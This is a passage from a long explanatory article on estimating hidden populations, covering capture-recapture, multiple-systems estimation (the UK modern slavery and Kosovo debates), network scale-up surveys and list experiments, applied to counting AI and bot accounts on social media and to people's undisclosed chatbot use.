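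A platform knows how many accounts it has, so it can work out how many are on none of the lists. If it has 100,000 accounts and 940 are listed, the other 99,060 are a mixture of people and missed AI accounts. The platform can then check a random sample of accounts.

### Making one list a random sample

The strongest fix is to replace list B with a random sample of all accounts, called an anchor stream, and check each sampled account carefully. A 5% random sample will contain about 5% of the accounts on list A and about 5% of those that aren't, no matter how the accounts on A were selected. This makes the two lists independent by design, so the analyst no longer has to assume that they are.

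Suppose the platform checks 5,000 of its 100,000 accounts and finds 200 AI accounts, of which 30 are on list A and 170 are not. The 170 represent 170 / 0.05 = 3,400 unlisted AI accounts. Adding the 600 that the platform already knows about gives 4,000. Here is how that compares with other ways of using the same sample:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample alone (200 / 0.05) | 4,000 | 3,470 to 4,530 |
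| Chapman's formula with list A | 3,900 | 2,690 to 5,100 |
| Anchor method with list A | 4,000 | 3,500 to 4,500 |
| Anchor method with a list of 3,000 AI accounts | 4,000 | 3,730 to 4,270 |

Chapman's formula does worst because it relies on just 30 shared accounts and doesn't use the platform's known sampling rate. List A barely improves on the sample alone because it contains only 15% of the AI accounts. A list with 75% of them would halve the margin of error. This is the same idea as Lumley's magic box, with the list as the box.

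The anchor method also copes with human accounts on list A. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, used it to count how many of 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta had had a recurrence. Hospitals had reported 83 recurrences, some of them wrongly. Reviewers then checked the medical records of 200 random patients and found 31 recurrences. Of the 17 sampled patients whom hospitals had reported, 14 really had a recurrence, so about 82% of the hospital reports were probably right. The calculation has two parts:

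- 82% of the 83 reported cases is about 68.
- The sample found 17 recurrences that hospitals hadn't reported, among 183 unreported patients. There were 946 unreported patients in all, so this represents 17 × 946 / 183, or about 88.

The anchor method gave an estimate of 156 recurrences, with a 95% interval from 119 to 199. Chapman's formula, applied as if every hospital report were correct, gave 178. The random sample alone gave 160, with a slightly wider interval, from 113 to 206. Doerfler and colleagues later reanalysed the same patients using only hospital reports that reviewers had confirmed, and estimated 161.5 recurrences, with an interval from 130 to 204.

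Ge and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 true cases among 1,000 people and a random sample of 100 of them. When only a third of the reports were right, Chapman's formula estimated 303 cases on average. The anchor method still averaged 100, but it was no more precise than the random sample alone, so a very poor list doesn't bias the estimate but doesn't improve it either. An analyst with several lists can merge them into one before applying the method, and any dependence among the lists then doesn't matter.

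These estimates depend on the people who check the sample identifying AI accounts correctly. Suppose they recognise all 30 of the sampled AI accounts on list A, because those accounts are crude, but only 110 of the other 170. The anchor method then gives 600 + 110 / 0.05 = 2,800, and the Lincoln-Petersen formula also gives 600 × 140 / 30 = 2,800. If the checkers had missed listed and unlisted accounts equally often, Lincoln-Petersen would have given the correct 4,000, but the anchor method's estimate would have been too low. Neither method can correct for checkers who find the same accounts easy to recognise as the people who made the list did.

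Platforms could take such a sample today. Lumley wrote in StatsChat that random sampling is usually the hard part of this kind of work, but is easy for Twitter. Outsiders have to approximate it. *Estimating the Bot Population on Twitter via Random Walk Based Sampling* (Fukuda, Nakajima and Shudo, 2022) describes a method in which a program moves from account to account through lists of friends and followers. The method allows for private accounts and for Twitter's limits on how many connections a program can retrieve at a time. A random walk visits well-connected accounts more often, so the analyst has to give them less weight.

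## Does adding more lists make the hidden number knowable?

Researchers outside a platform usually can't draw a random sample of its accounts, but they may be able to find a third or fourth list of AI accounts. Statisticians call capture-recapture with three or more lists multiple-systems estimation. An analyst with only two lists has to assume that they are independent, while the overlaps among three lists provide evidence of how they depend on one another. The analyst still has to assume something about the accounts on no list, and nobody can test that assumption with the lists alone.

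### What a third list adds

Suppose three teams have each made a list of a platform's AI accounts, with no human accounts among them. Every account has a pattern, such as "on A and B but not C". K lists give 2^K − 1 patterns that the teams can count, so three lists give 7 and five lists give 31. The remaining pattern is "on no list". Here are the counts for lists A, B and C:

| | On A and B | On A, not B | On B, not A | On neither |
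|---|---|---|---|---|
| On C | 5 | 20 | 15 | 150 |
| Not on C | 25 | 300 | 200 | ? |

The teams have found 715 accounts. Among those on C, the odds that an account on A is also on B are 5 to 20, or 0.25. For an account not on A, the odds are 15 to 150, or 0.10. Being on A therefore multiplies the odds of being on B by 2.5, so A and B overlap more than independent lists would.

Now assume that being on A also multiplies the odds by 2.5 among accounts that are not on C. There, the odds for an account on A are 25 to 300, or 1 to 12, so the odds for an account not on A must be 1 to 30. Since 200 accounts are on B alone, 6,000 must be on no list, and the total is 6,715. The same calculation in one line is:

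unseen accounts = (300 × 200 × 150 × 5) / (25 × 20 × 15) = 6,000

An analyst who had only lists A and B and assumed they were independent would have estimated 350 × 245 / 30, or about 2,860 accounts in total.

The statistician Stephen Fienberg introduced a general version in 1972, using log-linear models, which predict the count for each pattern by multiplying factors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The model for this example starts from the 6,000 accounts on no list. It has a factor for each list (1/20 for A, 1/30 for B and 1/40 for C) and one for each pair (2.5 for A and B, 2.67 for A and C, and 3 for B and C). The predicted number on A and B but not C is 6,000 × 1/20 × 1/30 × 2.5 = 25. The predicted number on all three lists is 6,000 multiplied by all six factors, which is 5.

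Those seven numbers fit the seven counts exactly. But the model could also include an eighth number, a three-way factor that applies only to accounts on all three lists. Seven counts can't determine eight numbers, so analysts usually set the three-way factor to 1, an assumption they call "no three-way interaction". If the factor were 2, there would be 3,000 unseen accounts, and if it were 0.5, there would be 12,000. Both values fit the seven counts exactly. A fourth list would let the analyst estimate the three-way factors, but it would add a four-way factor, which the analyst would have to set by assumption. However many lists there are, the model has one more unknown than there are counts.

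Chance also has a large effect, because the estimate is proportional to the smallest count. If the three lists shared 2 accounts instead of 5, the unseen number would be 2,400, and if they shared 8 it would be 9,600. Chance commonly produces differences of that size, and a few failed matches between lists could too. Even if the three-way factor is exactly 1, a 95% interval for the unseen number runs from about 1,800 to 20,000.

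### The UK's modern slavery estimate

These problems are central to a dispute about how many people are victims of modern slavery in the UK. In 2013, the National Crime Agency knew of 2,744 potential victims. Bernard Silverman, a statistician who was then the Home Office's chief scientific adviser, estimated how many more there were. In *Modern Slavery*, Silverman (2014) sorted the known cases into six lists, from local authorities, police forces, charities and other non-governmental organisations, government bodies such as the Border Force, the general public, and the National Crime Agency. Silverman (2020) said in a talk that finding the overlaps took weeks of work on thousands of records. He then combined the police and National Crime Agency lists, leaving five lists and 31 patterns.

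The chosen model included factors for dependence between six of the ten pairs of lists. Being known to a local authority multiplied the odds of being known to a charity by about 4.6, perhaps because the two refer people to each other. Cases reported by the public were less likely to be on most other lists, perhaps because those reports often lacked the details needed to match them. The model gave a total of about 11,300 victims, with a 95% interval of roughly 10,000 to 13,000. Silverman called the findings tentative. The estimate became part of the government's strategy leading to the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

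The critics had two main objections, and the small overlap between the lists made both more serious. Only 221 of the 2,744 people were on more than one list, and 7 were on three or more.

The first objection was to how Silverman chose the model. The procedure added pair factors one at a time and kept only the statistically significant ones, but it calculated the interval as if the right factors had been known from the start. Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, included all ten pair factors instead. The estimate barely changed, at 11,233, but the interval widened to between 6,155 and 20,761. They also simulated 10,000 datasets in which the true number of unseen victims was 8,432. Silverman's procedure gave 12,193 on average, and its 95% intervals contained the true number only 39.1% of the time. Including all ten factors raised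 this to 94.4%.

Whitehead and colleagues also objected to setting every three-way factor to 1. They started with all the two-way and three-way factors and removed those that didn't improve the fit enough to justify the added complexity. The resulting model had two three-way factors and gave a total of 5,552, with an interval (4,407 to 7,485) that doesn't overlap with Silverman's. This model does better than Silverman's on the Akaike information criterion but worse on the Bayesian information criterion, both standard measures for comparing models. Whitehead and colleagues concluded that no method was likely to produce a reliable total from such sparse data.

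Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, found similar instability in a newer version of the procedure. The UK interval was about 10,000 to 15,000 with a significance threshold of 0.02, but widened to 10,000 to 30,000 with a very slightly stricter threshold.

### The defence

Silverman (2019), in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, reanalysed the data and found that every existing method was unstable on at least some datasets. Some models gave UK totals above 20,000, but these disappeared when Silverman left out the general public's list. In Dutch data, merging the two smallest lists raised one estimate from about 60,000 to 146,000. Silverman proposed a Bayesian method that starts by assuming pair factors are probably close to 1 and drops those without clear evidence. It gave a UK range of about 11,000 to 14,000.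 Whitehead and colleagues object that this method still fixes the three-way factors at 1, so no data could change that assumption.

Vincent, Bales and colleagues defended the method in a 2020 letter, *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation*. According to the critics' answer, *Whitehead et al. Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”* (2020), the letter argued, among other things, that the method is widely accepted and that the simulations should have assumed that the four pair factors Silverman dropped really were absent. Whitehead and colleagues reply that a method should work whatever the truth is.

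The defenders have partly fixed the problem of model choice. Newer software chooses the model again for each of many resampled datasets, so the interval reflects how much the choice varies. This gives a UK interval of 9,300 to 14,300. In one simulated example, such intervals contained the true value 90% of the time. Nobody has found an equivalent fix for the three-way factors. In March 2020, the UK's Office for National Statistics recommended against repeating the method, citing changes in the data sources and problems with the model.

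Binette and Steorts also ran a test that supports the method. They treated one list as the whole population and used the other lists to estimate its size. For example, local authorities knew of 94 people, 40 of whom were also on other lists, so an accurate method should give an estimate near 94 from the overlaps among those 40. Across the UK, Dutch and Australian data, the newer version of Silverman's procedure produced intervals that contained the list's true size about 90% of the time, and its estimates were on average about 16% too low. But the test includes only people whom at least one organisation had found, so it can't show how well the method counts people whom no organisation could have found.

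### Two answers from the same Kosovo data

Supporters also point to Kosovo. *Multiple Systems Estimation*, by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, describes a 2002 study that used 4,400 documented deaths to estimate that 10,356 Kosovar Albanian civilians died between March and June 1999. Critics doubted that so many deaths could have gone unrecorded. A survey covering a longer period had put the number at 12,000, with an interval from 5,500 to 18,300. A later project that tried to record every victim counted about 14,000 deaths and disappearances in 1998 and 1999, including some soldiers. Most of the 14,000 fell within the study's four months. The Kosovo data were much better than the UK's, since 27% of the documented deaths were on more than one of the four lists.

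Even so, the answer depends heavily on the assumption. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, reanalysed the same 4,400 deaths. They estimated 16,941 deaths (interval 5,304 to 28,579) when they assumed no four-way interaction. They estimated 9,691 (interval 8,074 to 11,308) when they instead assumed that two of the lists, from the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch, were independent of each other.

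Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues argue that every such estimate combines a description of the overlaps, which analysts can check against the data, with an identifying assumption, which links the overlaps to the people on no list. They say analysts tend to confuse the two. Comparing how well models fit the overlaps helps only with the description. Two models can fit equally well and give very different totals, so an analyst has to defend the identifying assumption using knowledge of how people compiled the lists. For example, the researchers behind the two Kosovo lists had interviewed refugees in similar places and made no obvious effort to include or avoid each other's witnesses.

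Adding lists can make the assumption behind the estimate harder to defend. With two lists, the assumption is that they are independent. With three, it is that the odds ratio between two of them is the same for items on the third list as for items off it, as in the example. With four, it is that certain ratios of odds ratios are equal, which almost nobody could judge from knowing how the lists were made. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues suggest assuming that two of the lists are independent where there is a good reason to, and publishing no estimate if no assumption can be justified.

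Extra lists also do little about cases that are hard for everyone to find. Binette and Steorts calculated the error for a population in which three-quarters of members are on no list and some are easier to find than others. Even when these differences were moderate, the estimate was only about half the true total. Adding a third list reduced the error significantly, but going from three to six made almost no difference.

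### Sizing the web from overlaps

Researchers have used overlapping lists to estimate the size of the web. In 1998, Steve Lawrence and C. Lee Giles compared the pages that six search engines returned and applied the two-list formula to pairs of engines. They pointed out that the engines tended to find the same pages, so their result was a lower bound. In 2004, Adrian Dobra and Stephen Fienberg reanalysed the data with a log-linear model that allowed for some pages being easier for every engine to find. Their estimate was about 2.5 times the original, according to *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026).

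Paris and colleagues used repeated crawls by a single program instead of several search engines. Twice a year, a crawler started from the websites of about 150 German universities and stopped after collecting about 100 million records. If each crawl is a random sample containing a share c of all the pages it could reach, and a share α of pages survives each year, then the share of one crawl's pages that reappear t years later should be c × α^t. In 15 crawls from 2013 to 2021, the overlap fell steadily as the gap between crawls grew, at a rate that implied α = 0.73. Extrapolating to a gap of zero years gave c = 0.46, meaning that each crawl captured about 46% of the reachable pages.

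Unlike ordinary capture-recapture, this method allows for pages that disappear. But it still assumes that each crawl is a random sample of pages, and the overlaps can't test that. The crawler starts from the same sites every time and follows links outwards, so it probably returns to well-linked pages more often than a random sample would. If that doubled the overlap between every pair of crawls, the points would still lie on a straight line, and a true coverage of 23% would look like 46%.

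### Possible lists of AI accounts

For AI accounts, an analyst might be able to get four kinds of list: accounts that the platform has removed, accounts that academic detectors have flagged, accounts that users have reported, and records leaked from people who run such accounts. Every pair of these is likely to be dependent:

| Pair of lists | Likely dependence |
|---|---|
| Removals and user reports | Too much overlap, because platforms act on reports |
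| Removals and academic detectors | Too much if both look for the same crude signs, too little if the platform removes accounts before researchers can check them |
| Removals and leaked records | Too much if the platform uses the leak to find accounts, too little if the operator has already deleted its records of lost accounts |
| Academic detectors and user reports | Too much, because both tend to catch accounts that post often and in public |
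| Academic detectors and leaked records | Too much if researchers train their detectors on the leaked accounts |
| User reports and leaked records | Too much if the leak comes from a clumsy operation, too little if it comes from a careful one |

Four lists would allow the analyst to include a factor for each of these pairs, but the model would still have trouble with accounts found in groups. Log-linear models treat each account as a separate case, but a leak might expose 500 accounts at once, and a platform often removes a whole network on the same day. Whitehead and colleagues raise a similar problem with trafficked families and groups of friends.

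Accounts also come and go. *Modern Slavery Research* describes a similar problem in Silverman's ongoing work to count the IP addresses involved in online child sexual abuse. Authorities block some addresses and others drop out of use, so the project combines multiple-systems estimation with a model of how addresses appear and disappear.

None of this helps with careful accounts whose operators' records never leak. They have almost no chance of being on any of the four lists, so the model would miss them just as the two-list formula does. In Theodoro's simulation of AI agents' logs, the interval from a three-list estimate contained the true number 95.2% of the time when each log lost records independently. When a session's three logs shared the same loss rate, so that some sessions were poorly recorded in all three, the interval contained the true number only 19.4% of the time.

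Leaked records are valuable because they can include accounts that nobody had noticed. An analyst could use them to repeat Binette and Steorts's test. If a leak revealed all 500 accounts of one operation, the analyst would take only those accounts, estimate their number from the overlaps among the other three lists, and compare the estimate with 500. An estimate of 200 would show that the method misses most of this operation's accounts. It would be weaker evidence about other operations, especially those careful enough not to leak.

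### What a range could still show

An analyst can at least report how the total changes under different assumptions. For the three lists at the start of this section, the results are:

| Assumption | Estimated total | Share on at least one list |
|---|---|---|
| All three lists are independent | 2,760 | 26% |
| A and B are independent | 2,860 | 25% |
| The three-way factor is 2 | 3,715 | 19% |
| The three-way factor is 1 | 6,715 | 11% |
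| The three-way factor is 0.5 | 12,715 | 6% |

The totals differ almost fivefold, even before allowing for chance. But under all five assumptions, the teams have found at most about a quarter of the accounts. That would be useful evidence if a platform claimed to have caught nearly all of them, though the analyst would have to explain why dependence between the lists is unlikely to be more extreme than the five assumptions allow. For example, if the three lists mostly caught different kinds of account, the true total could be much lower.

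Changes over time may be easier to estimate than totals, because the analyst only needs to know that the three-way factor has stayed the same, not what it is. Suppose that with the factor set to 1, the estimate of unseen accounts rises from 6,000 this year to 9,000 next year. If the factor were really 2 in both years, the unseen number would have risen from 3,000 to 4,500. The increase is 50% either way. However, a constant factor is a strong assumption for AI accounts, because operators switch to better models and platforms change how they search.

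Whitehead and colleagues suggest tracking the number of known cases instead, adjusted for known changes in how organisations find them. That number also rises when a platform looks harder, but readers can see this weakness more easily than a wrong three-way factor.

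## Can users be surveyed about the bots they meet?

A bot that no platform or researcher has caught may still have followers who suspect it is a bot. The network scale-up method is meant to use this kind of knowledge. Researchers estimate a hidden group's size by asking a random sample of people how many of its members they know, so nobody has to admit to belonging to the group.

### Counting people through their acquaintances

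The anthropologist H. Russell Bernard, the oceanographer Peter Killworth and colleagues developed the method, and in 1989 they published a study that used it to estimate deaths in the Mexico City earthquake. Suppose a respondent knows 200 people, and 2 of them use illegal drugs. That suggests that 1% of the population does. One person's circle is a poor guide, so the method adds up everybody's answers:

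hidden group's share = members known by all respondents / people known by all respondents

Few people can say how many people they know, so researchers ask about groups whose size is on record, such as doctors or widowers:

network size = (people known in those groups / total size of those groups) × population

Someone who knows 6 people in groups that make up 2% of the population probably knows about 300 people. *Population Size Estimation of People Who Use Illicit Drugs and Alcohol*, a study in Iran, used an average of 308. To "know" someone usually means that both people know each other and have been in contact in the past two years.

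In *Estimation of Seroprevalence, Rape, and Homelessness in the United States* (1998), Killworth, McCarty and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample about 29 groups of known size and 3 of unknown size. They estimated that 800,000 Americans had HIV, with a margin of error of 43,000, which agreed closely with medical estimates. Their estimate of 526,000 homeless people was well within the published range, and their estimate of 194,000 women raped in the past year was in the middle of the range for that figure.

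### What people don't know about their friends

Researchers have since identified three standard sources of error. One is barrier effects, which arise because people don't mix at random. Kadushin et al. (2006) surveyed 5,892 people in 14 American communities about heroin use and found that drug users tended to know more drug users than other people did. If the sample is drawn from the whole population, this clustering mostly adds noise, because a few respondents know many users and most know none. The clustering biases the estimate if the survey misses people who know unusually many users, such as homeless people, or if users know fewer people than average.

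Transmission error occurs when respondents don't know that a friend belongs to the group, which makes the estimate too low. Recall error occurs when they forget people or guess.

Feehan and Salganik (2014), in *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method*, dealt with much of this by starting from a simple fact: every report that someone makes is a report about somebody. If an entire town answered the survey, and nobody wrongly named an outsider, then:

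hidden group's size = total reports / average number of people who would report each member

Suppose 100 of a town's 10,000 adults inject drugs, and each of them knows 150 other adults, 50 of whom know about the drugs. If every adult reports how many drug injectors they know, the reports add up to 100 × 50 = 5,000. Dividing by 50 gives the correct answer, 100. The basic method instead divides by the number of people the average adult knows. If that is 200, the estimate is 5,000 / 200 = 25, a quarter of the true number, because drug injectors know only three-quarters as many people as the average adult does, and only a third of those people know about the drugs.

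The generalised method needs information from the hidden group itself. To study drug injectors, for example, researchers have to interview a sample of them and ask questions such as how many widowers they know and how many of those widowers know that they inject. The groups asked about have to be typical. Feehan and Salganik suggest that postal workers would be suitable but drug counsellors wouldn't, since counsellors are much more likely than most people to know who injects.

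The method still assumes that nobody reports a person who isn't in the group. If half the adults in the town each wrongly counted one acquaintance, there would be 10,000 reports and the estimate would double to 200. Feehan and Salganik worked out in theory how to correct for false reports, but couldn't find a practical way to collect the data this requires.

### Five answers for one city

In *Assessing Network Scale-up Estimates for Groups Most at Risk of HIV/AIDS*, Salganik, Fazito and colleagues (2011) compared five estimates of heavy drug use in Curitiba, a Brazilian city of 1.8 million. They interviewed 500 adults, who reported knowing 3,075 heavy drug users among an estimated 92,003 acquaintances.

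| Method | Estimated share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Asking people about their own use (2004) | 0.3% | 0% to 0.7% |
| Asking people about their own use (2010) | 0.6% | 0% to 1.6% |
| Multiplier | 0.6% | 0.3% to 3.2% |
| Basic scale-up | 3.3% | 2.7% to 4.1% |
| Generalised scale-up | 6.3% | 4.5% to 8.0% |

The multiplier method resembles capture-recapture. In one city, a treatment programme had 423 heavy drug users enrolled, and 3.7% of a separate sample of users were in it, which implies about 11,500 users in the city.

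Salganik and colleagues had expected scale-up to give higher figures, but not five to ten times higher. People often hide their own drug use, so the direct figures are probably too low. But respondents may also have counted acquaintances who used drugs only occasionally. In an earlier Brazilian survey, almost half of respondents thought someone who had tried marijuana once or twice in their life was at severe risk.

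The Curitiba survey also included questions about 20 groups of known size. Most estimates were reasonable, but they tended to be too high for small groups and too low for large ones. The 95% intervals contained the true size only 25% of the time, so the narrow margins of error on scale-up estimates are not very reliable.

### Applying it to bots

No published study appears to have used scale-up to count bots or AI accounts. *Studying Fake News via Network Analysis* proposes a way to count the recipients of a false story and describes it as based on scale-up, but it uses the two-list formula from capture-recapture.

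Social media platforms record exactly whom each user follows, so researchers would not have to estimate network sizes by asking how many doctors or widowers people know. They could show each respondent 50 random accounts from their own list and ask which are bots. This would also remove most recall error.

However, according to *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), Twitter's social bots produce more content than humans but reply to and mention others less, and are only weakly integrated into the network. On the invented platform, AI runs 50 of the 1,000 accounts. If each has a fifth as many human followers as the average person does, AI accounts make up only about 1% of the accounts that people follow, though they are 5% of all accounts. If respondents instead judged the last 100 posts they had seen, and every post were equally likely to be seen, about 34 would come from AI accounts.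 The survey question therefore determines whether the answer is closer to the AI share of accounts or of posts.

The generalised method could correct for this if researchers knew how many people would recognise a typical bot. They can't interview bots, and covert operators are unlikely to cooperate. A platform could ask a sample of followers of bots it has already caught whether they had suspected the accounts were bots. But caught bots are probably easier to recognise than the rest, so the correction would be too small.

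### Mistaking people for bots

False reports matter most when the hidden group is rare. Suppose 1% of the accounts that respondents judge are bots, and respondents recognise 40% of them but also mistake 2% of humans for bots. They correctly report 0.4% of accounts and wrongly report 2% of the other 99%, or 1.98%. The total is 2.4%, and more than four-fifths of it is false alarms. Here is the same calculation for other true shares:

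| True share of bots | Share reported as bots | False alarms among the reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 2.4% | 83% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 49% |
| 20% | 9.6% | 17% |

If the share of bots rises from 1% to 20%, the share that users report only quadruples. The Rogan-Gladen formula can correct for this only if researchers know users' error rates precisely. If users mistake 2.4% of humans for bots, a reported share of 2.4% could mean that there are no bots.

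Real users may recognise bots about as badly as this. The security company Surfshark ran a simulation in which 1,722 people tried to spot AI accounts commenting on social media. Participants spotted 50.2% of the hostile bots but only 38% of the friendly, reasonable ones, according to a Korean news report, Kim's *The friendlier AI bots are, the harder they are to recognise* (2026). Surfshark sells security products, and results from a simulation may not carry over to real feeds. If friendly bots really are harder to spot, though, users' reports would over-represent the hostile ones.

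### Why people overestimate bots

In *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (2023), Yan, Yang and colleagues at Indiana University asked 964 people what percentage of social media accounts are bots. They recruited the respondents through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Respondents guessed about all accounts instead of counting those they know, so this isn't scale-up. Their average guess was 31.9%. Twitter's own figure was 5%, a 2017 academic estimate was 9% to 15%, and Elon Musk had suggested 20%. All of these figures are disputed, and Gallwitz and Kreil would say that academic estimates of this kind mostly count false positives, which would make the public's guess even further off.

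The participants then labelled 20 Twitter profiles, half of them bot-like, as bot or human, without being told which answers were right. Afterwards the average guess rose to 37.8%. Yan and colleagues suggest that people generalise from a few examples to all of social media, much as heavy viewers of violent television overestimate real violence. The study had no control group, so some of the rise could come from asking the same question twice.

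Most participants were fairly confident that they could recognise bots, but their confidence explained only about 1% of the variation in their accuracy. Those whose confidence rose during the task did slightly worse. A researcher therefore couldn't make a survey about bots reliable by keeping only the confident respondents.

People also disagree about what a bot is. Yan and colleagues note that people use the word for fake profiles, spammers and fully automated accounts, and that it is a convenient label for people with opposing political views. In 2026 an unproven story spread that Ukrainian strikes on data centres had silenced Russian bots. The researcher Renée DiResta, quoted by the Ukrainian outlet Texty in *Why people see bots where there are none*, said the story supports the comforting belief that one's political opponents aren't real. Some people don't know the word. *Human Perception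 of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024) cites a finding that about two-thirds of Americans had heard of bots.

Elmas (2026), also at Indiana, studied suspicion without a survey in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* The study used the Twitter accounts that people submitted to the bot detector Botometer. Excluding bulk requests, there were 1.18 million checks of 834,749 accounts between 2020 and 2023. The median checked account was almost four years old and had 591 followers, compared with two years and 154 followers for Twitter accounts in general. People mostly checked accounts visible enough to attract attention, so a new bot with few followers would often escape suspicion.

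Bot checks rose most sharply during the dispute over Musk's purchase of Twitter. Users surveyed at that time might have reported more bots even if the number of bots had stayed the same.

Suspicion from several people is more informative than suspicion from one. Accounts that several people suspected had higher bot scores, and Twitter was more likely to suspend them. A survey could use this by asking three people about each account and counting it as a bot only if at least two agreed. In the 1% example, that would cut false alarms from 83% of reports to about 25%, if people made their mistakes independently. Their mistakes may well not be independent, since an odd profile picture or an unpopular opinion can mislead all three. The rule would also count only 35% of the bots.

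### Asking people about their own AI use

A survey can instead ask people whether they use AI themselves. They know this with more certainty than a detector can provide, but they may not want to say. *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024) studied why people conceal their use, and asked 300 American users whether people who found out would criticise their abilities or judge their character.

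A list experiment hides individual answers. Researchers give one random group three harmless statements and another group the same three plus a sensitive one, and ask each person only how many are true. If the first group averages 1.30 true statements and the second 1.44, about 14% of people agree with the sensitive one. *Hidden Topics* (2026) explains that this works only if people report the number truthfully and the extra statement doesn't change their answers to the others. Anyone who answers "four" still reveals that they agree with the sensitive statement.

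Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, tried both approaches on 2,500 workers on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Of those asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help complete a study. The list experiment gave 14.2%, with an interval from 9.7% to 18.7%, so it provided no clear evidence that people were hiding their use. A list experiment would need about ten times as many respondents as a direct question to be equally precise.

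Sehgal and colleagues then checked actual behavior by matching chat histories donated by a separate group of 408 workers, who all used ChatGPT at least weekly, to their records on Prolific. Of these donors, 68.4% had used ChatGPT on at least one study. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly. If they behaved like the donors, at least 43% of all the surveyed workers had used it on a study, three times as many as the list experiment suggested.

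The donors may not be typical, and the program that labelled their chats makes mistakes. A single mistake could cause a worker to be wrongly counted as a user. But the donors had submitted an average of about 1,750 studies each, so many may have forgotten asking a chatbot for help once or twice. A list experiment can make people less embarrassed to report chatbot use, but it doesn't correct for forgetting.

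The share of people who use AI is also a poor measure of how much of their work it produces. ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of the donors' 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the submissions it helped with. A survey that asks whether people have ever used AI counts someone who used it once the same as someone who uses it every day.

Surveys can still cover uses that text detectors cannot identify. About half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which contain no prose to analyse. People can also report taking an argument from a chatbot and writing it up themselves, or using a chatbot in private groups that crawlers cannot reach.

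Scale-up may work better for people who write with a chatbot than for bots, because these people have friends and colleagues who can report on them. Researchers could also interview some of them, as the generalised method requires, and ask how many of their colleagues know that they write this way.

Surveys are least reliable for the people who produce the most AI-generated content. Someone who runs a network of fake accounts may never join a survey panel, and has good reason to lie if they do. Suppose one person runs all 50 AI accounts on the invented platform. If every account's owner answered a survey truthfully, only 1 in 951 would report running AI accounts, though those accounts publish 34% of the posts.

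## How many social media accounts and how much traffic are automated?

The best-known estimates of automated accounts are for Twitter, now X, and date from around 2022 or earlier. They range from under 5% to 68%, largely because people counted different accounts and defined "bot" differently. Figures for web traffic are newer and measure the requests that people and programs send to websites, rather than accounts. In June 2026 the internet company Cloudflare announced that bots were sending more than half of the requests for web pages on its network.

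### What the platforms reported

From 2013 Twitter told investors that false or spam accounts made up less than 5% of its users, and Moore found the same figure in its later annual reports. At first "users" meant all accounts active in a given month, but from 2018 it meant "monetizable daily active users", which are accounts that log in on a given day and can see adverts. Twitter had 237.8 million of these in mid-2022.

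The 5% figure left out many bots by design. Twitter allowed automated accounts, so one that posted weather readings was neither false nor spam. For several years the company also published the share of active users whose software contacted its servers without any action by the user. That share was 11% at first and later 8.5%. Moore points out that Twitter never made clear whether this group overlapped with the false or spam accounts.

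Musk said that Twitter based its 5% figure on a sample of only 100 accounts. According to the statistician Thomas Lumley, staff checked about 100 accounts a day. A single day's sample would have been nearly useless, since finding 5 false accounts among 100 gives a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 9%. Three months of daily samples, or about 9,000 accounts, would narrow that to between 4.5% and 5.5%, so sample size was a weak objection. The staff's ability to recognise a false account mattered more, and Twitter warned investors that it had applied "significant judgment" and that the true share could be higher.

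In 2018 Twitter said it was identifying 9.9 million potentially spammy or automated accounts a week. That is about 515 million a year, more than four times its 122 million daily users, yet the reported share of such accounts among daily users stayed below 5%. Moore finds these figures hard to reconcile. They are compatible if Twitter caught most of the accounts before they counted as daily users, because the 5% includes only the accounts that remained.

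Facebook reported on a different group, "duplicate or false" accounts. There were about 83 million in 2012. They made up 13% to 14% of monthly users in 2017 and about 16% from 2018 to 2020. By 2020, that was 448 million accounts. Facebook's staff estimated the share by reviewing a "limited sample" of accounts. Facebook expects one account per person, so a teacher with separate accounts for family and work counts as having a duplicate. The 16% therefore includes accounts run by people and is not an estimate of bots. It is also six years old, and the number of fake accounts can change a great deal in that time.

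### What outside researchers estimated

Varol, Ferrara and colleagues estimated in *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017) that 9% to 15% of active English-language Twitter accounts were bots, which is the most widely known academic figure. They monitored about 10% of public tweets for three months from October 2015. They kept English-language accounts with at least 200 tweets in total and at least 90 in those three months, which left about 14 million accounts and excluded people who only read Twitter.

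A program that later became Botometer gave each account a score from 0 to 1, using 1,150 features such as the timing of its tweets, its choice of words and the age of the accounts it interacted with. The range of 9% to 15% comes from training the program on different examples. Varol and colleagues estimated that 9% of accounts were bots when they trained it on bots that decoy accounts had attracted some years earlier, and up to 15% when they trained it on 3,000 more recent accounts that volunteers had labelled by looking at their profiles. The range therefore isn't a margin of error, and the true share could lie outside it.

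The volunteers agreed on only 75% of the accounts that more than one of them labelled. Judged by their labels, the program wrongly flagged 15% of humans and missed 11% of bots. With these error rates, the Rogan-Gladen formula turns a flagged share of 15% into zero, and 9% into −8%. These results don't mean that Twitter had no bots, because the real false-positive rate was probably lower. Varol and colleagues picked 300 accounts from each tenth of the score range, so humans with bot-like scores were much more common among the labelled accounts than on Twitter. An analyst would need the real rate to correct the estimate. Varol and colleagues also note that the volunteers may have taken sophisticated bots for people, which would lead to undercounting bots.

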